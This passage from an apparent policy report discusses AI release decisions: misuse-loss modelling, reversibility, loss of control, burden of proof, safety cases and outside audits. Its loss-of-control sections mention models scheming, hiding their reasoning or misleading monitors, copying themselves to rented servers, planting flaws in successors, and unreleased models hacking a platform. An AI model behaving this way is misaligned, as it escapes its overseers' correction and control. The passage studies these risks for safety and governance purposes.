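total loss = attempts per week × share missed × harm per success × weeks until withdrawal

With the middle values, the loss is $1 million a week and $4 million in total. If the developer considers anything above $100 million unacceptable, the release looks safe. But three values for each of four factors make 81 futures, and the loss exceeds $100 million in 15 of them:

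| Weeks until withdrawal | Futures | Losses above $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 27 | 4 |
| 16 | 27 | 10 |

If the developer could always withdraw the model within a week, only 3 of the 81 futures would exceed the limit. In those three, the other factors all have their highest values and the loss is $1 billion a week, so they would exceed the limit even if the developer withdrew the model in a day.

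In this example, a long delay is no stronger a sign of failure than the highest value of any of the other three factors. Each appears in 10 of the 15 failures, so an algorithm such as PRIM would have no reason to single out the delay. The delay deserves attention because the developer has some control over it. To get down to three failures without shortening the delay, the developer would have to limit either attempts to one a week or the share missed to 0.1% in every future. Making the safeguards ten times better in every future would still leave five failures.

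The developer doesn't need probabilities to learn that faster withdrawal reduces the loss. An employee who expects one attempt a week and another who expects 100 can both see this. The result also holds for other limits. Withdrawing within a week cuts the number of failures from 31 to 12 with a limit of $10 million, and from 5 to none with a limit of $1 billion.

The developer has to judge how likely the bad futures are before deciding how much to spend on faster withdrawal. Withdrawing the model after one week instead of 16 saves $15,000 in the mildest future and $15 billion in the worst, so spending $20 million to arrange it would be worthwhile in some futures but not in others. The developer also has to consider false alarms, which would take the model away from people using it harmlessly.

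Much of the delay may come from failing to notice the problem. Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractors' platforms for about 11 months, roughly three times the longest delay in the example. Even a developer that can switch off a model in an hour needs a way to detect problems that would justify doing so.

### When attackers adapt

The example assumes that attackers behave the same way every week. In a future with 100 attempts a week, of which safeguards miss 0.1%, and $10 million of harm per success, the loss over 16 weeks is $16 million. If attackers share what works, and the share of attempts missed rises to 1% after four weeks and 10% after eight, the loss is $844 million. Withdrawing the model after one week limits the loss to $1 million in either case, so fast withdrawal is even more valuable when attackers learn.

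Withdrawing a model quickly is less valuable against attackers who plan ahead. If they expect a quick withdrawal, they can prepare in advance and fit 16 weeks' worth of attempts into the first week, so the withdrawal doesn't reduce the number of attempts. Limiting how many people have access in the first week might help more, because it restricts attempts while the developer is still learning.

### How far can a developer undo a release?

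The example also assumes that the harm stops when the developer withdraws the model. This depends on the type of release.

When a developer hosts a model on its own servers, it can cut off a user, remove a feature or bring back an older version, but it can't take back a laboratory plan that somebody has already saved. Rival companies may also have used the model's answers to train their own models. Withdrawing the model gets harder as more people depend on it. For example, a hospital that has built its records system around the model may need months to replace it.

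A developer can cause irreversible harm with a model it never releases, even though internal use looks easier to reverse because only the developer's own staff are involved. Staff may let the model write the company's code and help train later models. If it puts a flaw into its successor, switching it off won't remove that flaw, and people outside the company have little chance of noticing. Withdrawing a model from the public doesn't end this risk if staff keep using it.

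Publishing the weights is nearly irreversible, since the developer can't recall the copies. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* also points out that users can easily remove the training that makes such a model refuse harmful requests. In the example, the share missed would then be close to 100%. If the model stayed useful to attackers for two years, the loss would exceed $100 million for every combination of the other two factors, since even one attempt a week, at $1 million each, adds up to $104 million.

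That calculation leaves out improvements in defences over the two years and all the benefits of publishing the weights, such as letting outside researchers study the model and companies run it privately. Those benefits may be large enough to justify publishing many models. But a developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them, whereas starting with hosted access leaves it free to publish later.

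The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends matching the response to how fast a harm spreads and how hard it is to reverse. For harms that spread quickly and happen often, it prioritizes containing them promptly. For widespread harms that would be hard to undo, it recommends testing before release and keeping the ability to take over from the AI system, reduce its functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down. Yet fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for reporting incidents and near misses. Xavier similarly suggests that public bodies sort their uses of AI partly by how easily they could reverse an error, but has not tested the approach.

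### Loss of control

None of the example's assumptions hold for loss of control. Nobody knows how it would happen, the AI system itself may be the opponent that adapts, and its operators may be unable to withdraw it. Raising the longest delay from 16 weeks to 1,000 would not help, because the formula only applies if somebody can eventually switch the system off.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. An emergency plan can help with the first kind. For the second, the paper recommends investing immediately in resilience, to limit what an AI system could attack.

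Some parts of the planning methods still work here because they don't need a simulation. A developer can list the assumptions its safety depends on, as the US Army's planners did with Assumption-Based Planning. It may assume that a model under test can't reach the open internet, that monitoring covers everything the model does, and that staff could find and shut down every copy. It can check each assumption without knowing how a loss of control would unfold. Anthropic would have found its models' unintended internet access sooner if it had checked the first one.

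The developer can also give a model access in stages. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) focuses on where and for what purpose people use an AI system, because researchers know too little about how its abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. A coding agent might at first only read a company's software, then suggest changes, then make them on an isolated copy, and only later change the live version. This limits the damage it could do at each stage. But if a model is waiting for a better opportunity, its good behaviour with few permissions is weak evidence of how it will behave with more. The developer therefore needs more than a lack of problems so far to justify wider access, such as a new way to monitor the model or limit what it can damage.

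Warning signs have the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including deception, manipulation and scheming (covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's). A model that schemed successfully would not trigger that last indicator. The institute also recommends that engineers and executives agree on their responses beforehand, which would save time even if the warning came late.

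People can rehearse those responses. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants advise the American government during an invented AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario is both an emergency and a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario with a simulated National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

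An exercise like this can show that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, but not what a real AI system would do, because the organisers decide how the AI behaves in the exercise. Rehearsals also won't help if control is impossible to regain, so a developer still needs protections that work against routes to losing control that nobody has thought of. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better security for model weights, which would make a model harder to steal and could make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

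### Slow social harm

Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in reliable information, may involve no attacker and no emergency, and there is no single success whose damage can be entered in the formula. Withdrawing the model may also achieve little, because people who have stopped reading newspapers may not go back to them and can easily switch to another company's chatbot.

Crisis planners tend to miss such harms. Mengesha and colleagues chose scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible damage where they could, because the start of the crisis is easier to identify. In one of their scenarios about concentration of power, they rated none of the abilities as indispensable. They suggest that their list of abilities may have a gap, or that emergency response may not suit the problem.

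Staged access can be more informative here than it is for loss of control, because it creates a comparison group. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users normally become severely isolated within a year, and a new companion feature would raise this to 2.2%. A developer that randomly gave the feature to one group and withheld it from another would need about 80,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular chatbot has far more users than that, but the developer would have to withhold the feature from some of them for a year and measure isolation well enough to notice a small change.

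Even a very large trial can miss harms that affect everyone. If a chatbot causes newspapers to close, people in the comparison group lose their newspapers too. Researchers could compare regions instead, but there are far fewer regions than users, and readers in one region can still be affected by closures in another.

Listing assumptions is still useful. A developer may be assuming that users will check important claims, or that other sources of information will stay in business, and it can track both with surveys. For harms that build up over time, the World Internet Conference recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the resources to act early and to expand their response as conditions change.

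Rehearsing an emergency helps least with a slow harm, because there may never be a single event that prompts someone to call a meeting. When it releases the model, the developer could set a date for that meeting and decide which survey results would make it change the product.

### Is this only storytelling?

A critic can object that scenario work without a tested model is just storytelling. The researchers who studied the Inland Empire's water supply checked their simulation against weather records. Nobody has checked the 81-future formula against anything, and someone simply chose its numbers. If the delays were one, two and four weeks instead of one, four and 16, only nine futures would fail, and a four-week delay would look no worse than a two-week one. Whoever picks the futures can therefore influence the answer, as with the payoff table for the three release options.

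Computer modeling can also make a speculative story look like a finding. "The release fails in 15 of 81 futures" sounds more scientific than an executive's worry that the model would be withdrawn too slowly, but it may rest on the same guesses. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* adds that if several organisations plan with the same simulation, they might all make the same mistakes.

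Defenders of scenario work can reply that unaided judgement has the same gap, but that it is harder to see. An executive who approves a release after an hour's discussion also relies on beliefs about how many people will misuse the model, how well the filters work and how soon anyone would notice a problem. Other people can't point out errors in these beliefs unless someone writes them down.

This is a good reply, but it only defends scenarios as a way of exposing assumptions. It doesn't make the count of 15 in 81 evidence about the real risk. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) emphasizes using several models and discussion between experts, decision-makers and the public, which offers some protection against trusting any one story too much.

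Some conclusions don't depend on a model. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented servers. Officials can ask who would detect this, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let them order the cloud company to shut the servers down. If the country has no such law today, they can discover that whether or not the scenario is realistic.

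The developer can also correct its written assumptions after the release. Suppose it records about ten serious attempts a week in the first month. Only 27 of the 81 futures are still consistent with this. The loss exceeds $100 million in four of those 27, or in none if the developer can withdraw the model within a week. The developer should be careful about discarding the other 54 futures, because its records include only the attempts that somebody recognised.

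## Who should have to prove what before release?

A developer can count real attempts at misuse only after it releases a model. Before then, the evidence may be too weak to show whether the model is safe or dangerous, in which case the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer must hold the model back if it has to prove safety, but can release it if critics have to prove danger.

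### Three ways to assign the burden

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) favours a method that presumes a system is unsafe until its developer makes a convincing argument otherwise. Collman and colleagues also want developers to justify the risks they take. The best reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they know how they trained the model, can run tests that nobody else can, and profit from the release. If critics had to prove danger, the developer would hold much of the evidence they needed.

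Drug companies have long had to show that a drug is safe before they can sell it. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, had no proof that the drug caused serious harm, but she kept refusing approval because the company's evidence of safety was inadequate. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children, nearly all of them in other countries.

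Other people would put the burden on whoever wants to restrict AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, saying that policy had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

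The strongest argument for their view is that nobody can prove that a general-purpose tool will never contribute to a disaster, so a strict duty to prove safety could keep a useful technology off the market indefinitely. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of encryption software, which the American government once restricted because criminals could use it to hide their messages. Courts and officials later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

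Between these positions, the developer's duty could grow with how severe and irreversible the harm would be. Collman and colleagues point out that nuclear plants have to meet stricter standards than less dangerous projects. We can work out how the standard should rise. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost H, and holding back a safe one would cost D. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, release has the lower expected cost when

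p × H < (1 − p) × D, which means p < D ÷ (D + H)

If releasing an unsafe model would do as much harm as delaying a safe one, the developer only needs to be more than 50% sure that the model is safe, which is roughly the standard in a civil lawsuit. If it would do nine times as much harm, the developer needs to be 90% sure, and if it would do 999 times as much, 99.9% sure. When the harm would be permanent, the standard should be near the strict end of this range, because nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

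Kapoor and Narayanan apply a sliding scale to governments instead. They want stronger justification for a measure if it is based on harms that have not happened yet, burdens companies for what criminals might do, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The two scales are compatible. A government would need little evidence to make developers report test results on a danger that could do permanent damage, and much more to ban a model over a reversible harm.

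A sliding scale is the most sensible of the three positions, but anyone could abuse it by describing a terrible enough outcome to demand almost unlimited proof. One remedy is to make critics describe a plausible route to the harm first, and then make the developer show that it has closed that route. This wouldn't cover dangers nobody has thought of, so the developer would also need general protections, such as limits on what a new model can access.

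### Acting early or waiting

The burden of proof is a problem for governments as well as developers because of the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, quotes an early warning that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if AI abilities suddenly leap forward.

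The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions two kinds of rule that might ease the dilemma. One requires safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The two place the burden of proof differently, so while the evidence is unclear, a developer can proceed under the first but must wait under the second.

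Casper and colleagues warn against treating a lack of past disasters as evidence of safety. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the earlier formula for clean test runs.

Casper and colleagues also argue that insisting on evidence before making any rules can stop people from gathering it. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce evidence. Their 15 suggestions include registering frontier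 models with the government, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents, documenting how to shut a model down, and protecting whistleblowers.

Companies have a legal reason not to look too closely for dangers in their products. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a design flaw may later help someone sue the company. A company that records a danger can therefore be worse off in court than one that never investigated. Requiring every developer to keep records would remove much of the advantage of not investigating.

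Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of some people who call for more evidence. They compare these calls to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and report that a prominent article by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues did not disclose the industry ties of 5 of its 17 authors. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't refute the article. Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies, which is close to what Casper and colleagues concede about substantive rules.

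The two sides could therefore agree on a lot of regulation. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly sets process rules, such as requirements to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But whether a particular model may go on sale is a substantive question, and better records will not settle it if they are only available after the decision.

### Preparing for harm instead of guessing its odds

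Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should spend less effort estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe and more on coping with whatever happens. They argued the first point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and developed the second in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Like Frank Knight, they think a well-founded probability needs either many similar past cases or an exact model. We have neither for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

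Their alternative is resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They recommend protecting institutions such as the free press, building up technical expertise in government, and setting up early-warning systems and incident reporting, all of which they expect to help however AI develops. They also cautiously favour making AI widely available, partly through open models, so that defenders can use it and no company gains too much power. They concede that wide availability might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

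One approach to preventing biological attacks focuses on the steps an attacker would still have to complete after getting advice. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Screening can stop an attacker whether the advice came from a frontier model, an open model or a textbook, whereas restrictions on one developer's model affect only the people who would have used it.

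Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions on AI models can delay wide access to similar abilities by at most a few months. Hospitals, schools and power companies could use those months to repair their systems. So even on Kapoor and Narayanan's view, a short delay can be worthwhile if defenders are ready to use it.

The resilience view is less convincing for loss of control. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that AI may start rapidly improving itself within 2 to 10 years and gain abilities that Narayanan and Kapoor rule out. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to notice a system's bad behaviour in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, but recent reports about unreleased models weaken that expectation. In *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), people familiar with the most advanced models say these models hide their reasoning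 or mislead monitors about it.

Resilience also takes years to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has a poor record of investing in it. Their argument is a good reason to start building it now, but a developer deciding whether to release a model this month has to consider how well hospitals and laboratories are currently protected.

### Building a safety case

A developer that accepts the burden of proof needs a way to set out its argument. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, which is the main claim it has to establish, an argument, evidence, and a scope. A simple case for the danger of biological misuse might look like this:

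| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not meaningfully help novices to make a biological weapon |
| Argument | A novice would need help at several stages, and filters will block enough of it |
| Evidence | Laboratory trials, experts' attempts to get past the filters, and checks that the filters run everywhere |
| Scope | Access through the developer's own servers, with the current filters, for one year |

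A reviewer can question each part. The laboratory trials may have used an older model. The checks may have missed a platform, as Anthropic's staff did with its contractors. If the developer later publishes the model's weights, users can remove the filters, and the case no longer applies.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of argument developers can use to show that a model is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it from causing one, it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The last is for much more powerful systems, and developers must also show that the advisers are credible.

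Setting out the argument also makes it easier to see how confident the developer should be. If a case depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. A second argument for the same conclusion can raise confidence. If a developer is 80% sure that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and independently 80% sure that its safeguards would work if the model had it, there is a 96% chance that at least one argument is right. Most of that gain disappears if both arguments assume that the model performed as well as it could in tests.

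The claim can also be far stricter than direct evidence could support. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define an unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of at least 1 in 10 million of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million years of accident-free operation to show from experience alone that the risk was lower. The developer would have to rely almost entirely on reasoning about why the accident could not happen.

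Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. She would ask them to try to show that it is unsafe. She also objects that safety cases suit mature systems, whose designs change slowly and whose failures engineers already understand. Frontier models, by contrast, change every few months.

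The British Nimrod, a military patrol plane, shows the problem with confirmation. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case the year before, but it missed the fault. An official inquiry found that people had assumed from the start that the plane was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Experience with a design therefore doesn't prevent this mistake and may even encourage it.

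Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A safety case is still useful if a reviewer can point to a weak claim and the developer has to respond. One that only justifies a decision executives have already made could be worse than having no safety case.

OpenAI proposed something similar in September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Requiring proof before training continues makes sense because a model can do harm before its release.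 Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for hacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI Issues Safety Guidelines for AI Training* (Bu, 2026), OpenAI's guidelines require documentation of how the company trains the model to behave well, confines it and monitors it. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. A senior research manager, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

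The dissent report is a good response to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, provided its author can criticise colleagues without damaging their own career. The value of three vetoes depends on how independent the reviewers are. If each has an independent 50% chance of spotting a bad case, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time. If all three rely on the same briefing and want the same launch, that chance could be close to 50%. Vetoes also stop good projects. If three independent reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of sound cases, together they would stop about 27% of them.

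### Checking the developer's argument

Cotra (2026), who works for the evaluation organisation METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify. Many people want outside auditors to check developers' safety claims, but Cotra thinks companies first need to publish evidence specific enough to check. For example, a company that says its monitoring is "effective" gives an auditor nothing definite to check. It could instead publish the misbehaviour it planted as a test and what its monitors caught, so that other researchers could say whether the test was too easy.

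Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence of this kind and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, which are hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists who do not profit from faster AI development could help set standards. Readers could judge how well the investigators did their job, so a company would gain less by choosing friendly ones.

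Publication can reveal weaknesses to attackers and research to competitors. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but it can remove a great deal, as it did from METR's October assessment of Anthropic. Audits can still be useful before the science improves, because an auditor can check whether a filter is running on every platform without a settled theory of loss of control.

Outside evaluators also need companies to act on their findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study led by Stephen Casper, examined 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023. Casper and his co-authors identified 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they could find no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They also looked for policy effects from a slightly larger group of 211 findings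 and documented some for 40, only one of which involved binding action.

Companies may have quietly fixed some of the 86% of problems counted as having no response, because the study counted only responses that a company had published and explicitly linked to the finding. But outsiders can't tell a quiet repair from no repair. A rule that companies must answer each serious finding publicly, perhaps after a delay to protect users, would fix this with little burden on companies.

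Evaluators also depend on companies for access. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. The following month, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked closely with outside groups. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied wrongdoing and urged the company to keep the promise. Their letter is one side's account and doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But their worry about the promise applies to any voluntary arrangement, because a company can withdraw access when evaluators become inconvenient.

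Good evidence is of little use if the people making the decision don't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that executives have too little time and that AI can now write safety documents that read well although nobody at the company has thought them through. They propose a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which a decision-maker claims to understand a decision well enough to make it. The decision-maker would have to explain the safety argument, reason from it, predict what would happen in new situations, and challenge and revise the argument. The statement would also list what the person doesn't understand and say whether it matters.

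Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet. An executive could pass such a test and still release a dangerous model to make money, but would find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had explained the risk.

### Who pays for a mistake

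A strict burden of proof can also cause deaths. Suppose new models would each prevent 1,000 deaths a month, and a regulator holds back 20 of them for six months each. The delays result in 120,000 deaths. Suppose also that one of the 20 would have caused a disaster if released without delay. If the delay is certain to prevent the disaster, the policy saves lives overall only if the disaster would have killed more than 120,000 people. If the delay has a 50% chance of preventing it, the disaster would have to kill more than 240,000 for the policy to save lives on average.

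People lose less from a delayed release if they can already use a similar model. This weakens the case of a developer that defends a release by saying its rivals' models are just as dangerous, because if those models are also just as useful, society loses little when the developer waits.

Regulators may be too cautious because the public can see the people harmed by an approved product, but not the people a delayed product would have saved. In the 1960s and 1970s, American patients waited years longer than British patients for some heart drugs, but that delay is much less well known than the birth defects caused by thalidomide.

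Developers have the opposite incentive. Suppose that a delay would cost a company $5 billion and society as a whole $10 billion, and that a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage. The company can't lose more than it is worth, say $500 billion. By the earlier formula, society should accept a probability of disaster of up to about 0.1%, but the company, if it considered only its own losses, would accept about 1%. This is a good reason not to let the developer be the only judge of its own safety case, even if everyone there is honest.

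Competition makes delay more expensive for the developer, because customers may move to a rival. Bengio and colleagues warn that the pace of development can pressure companies to choose speed over managing risks. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and said that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson blamed the company's culture, in which rushing between launches left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

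Mills describes similar fears in November among employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of whom no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some worry that executives will put profit first. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Both companies have already accepted some delays despite competitive pressure.

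A company that delays on its own bears the whole commercial cost. OpenAI has proposed shared limits to change this. Under the proposal, a developer that stopped at a limit to prove its safeguards would know that its rivals had to do the same (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the level at which the check would apply or what a developer would have to prove to pass.
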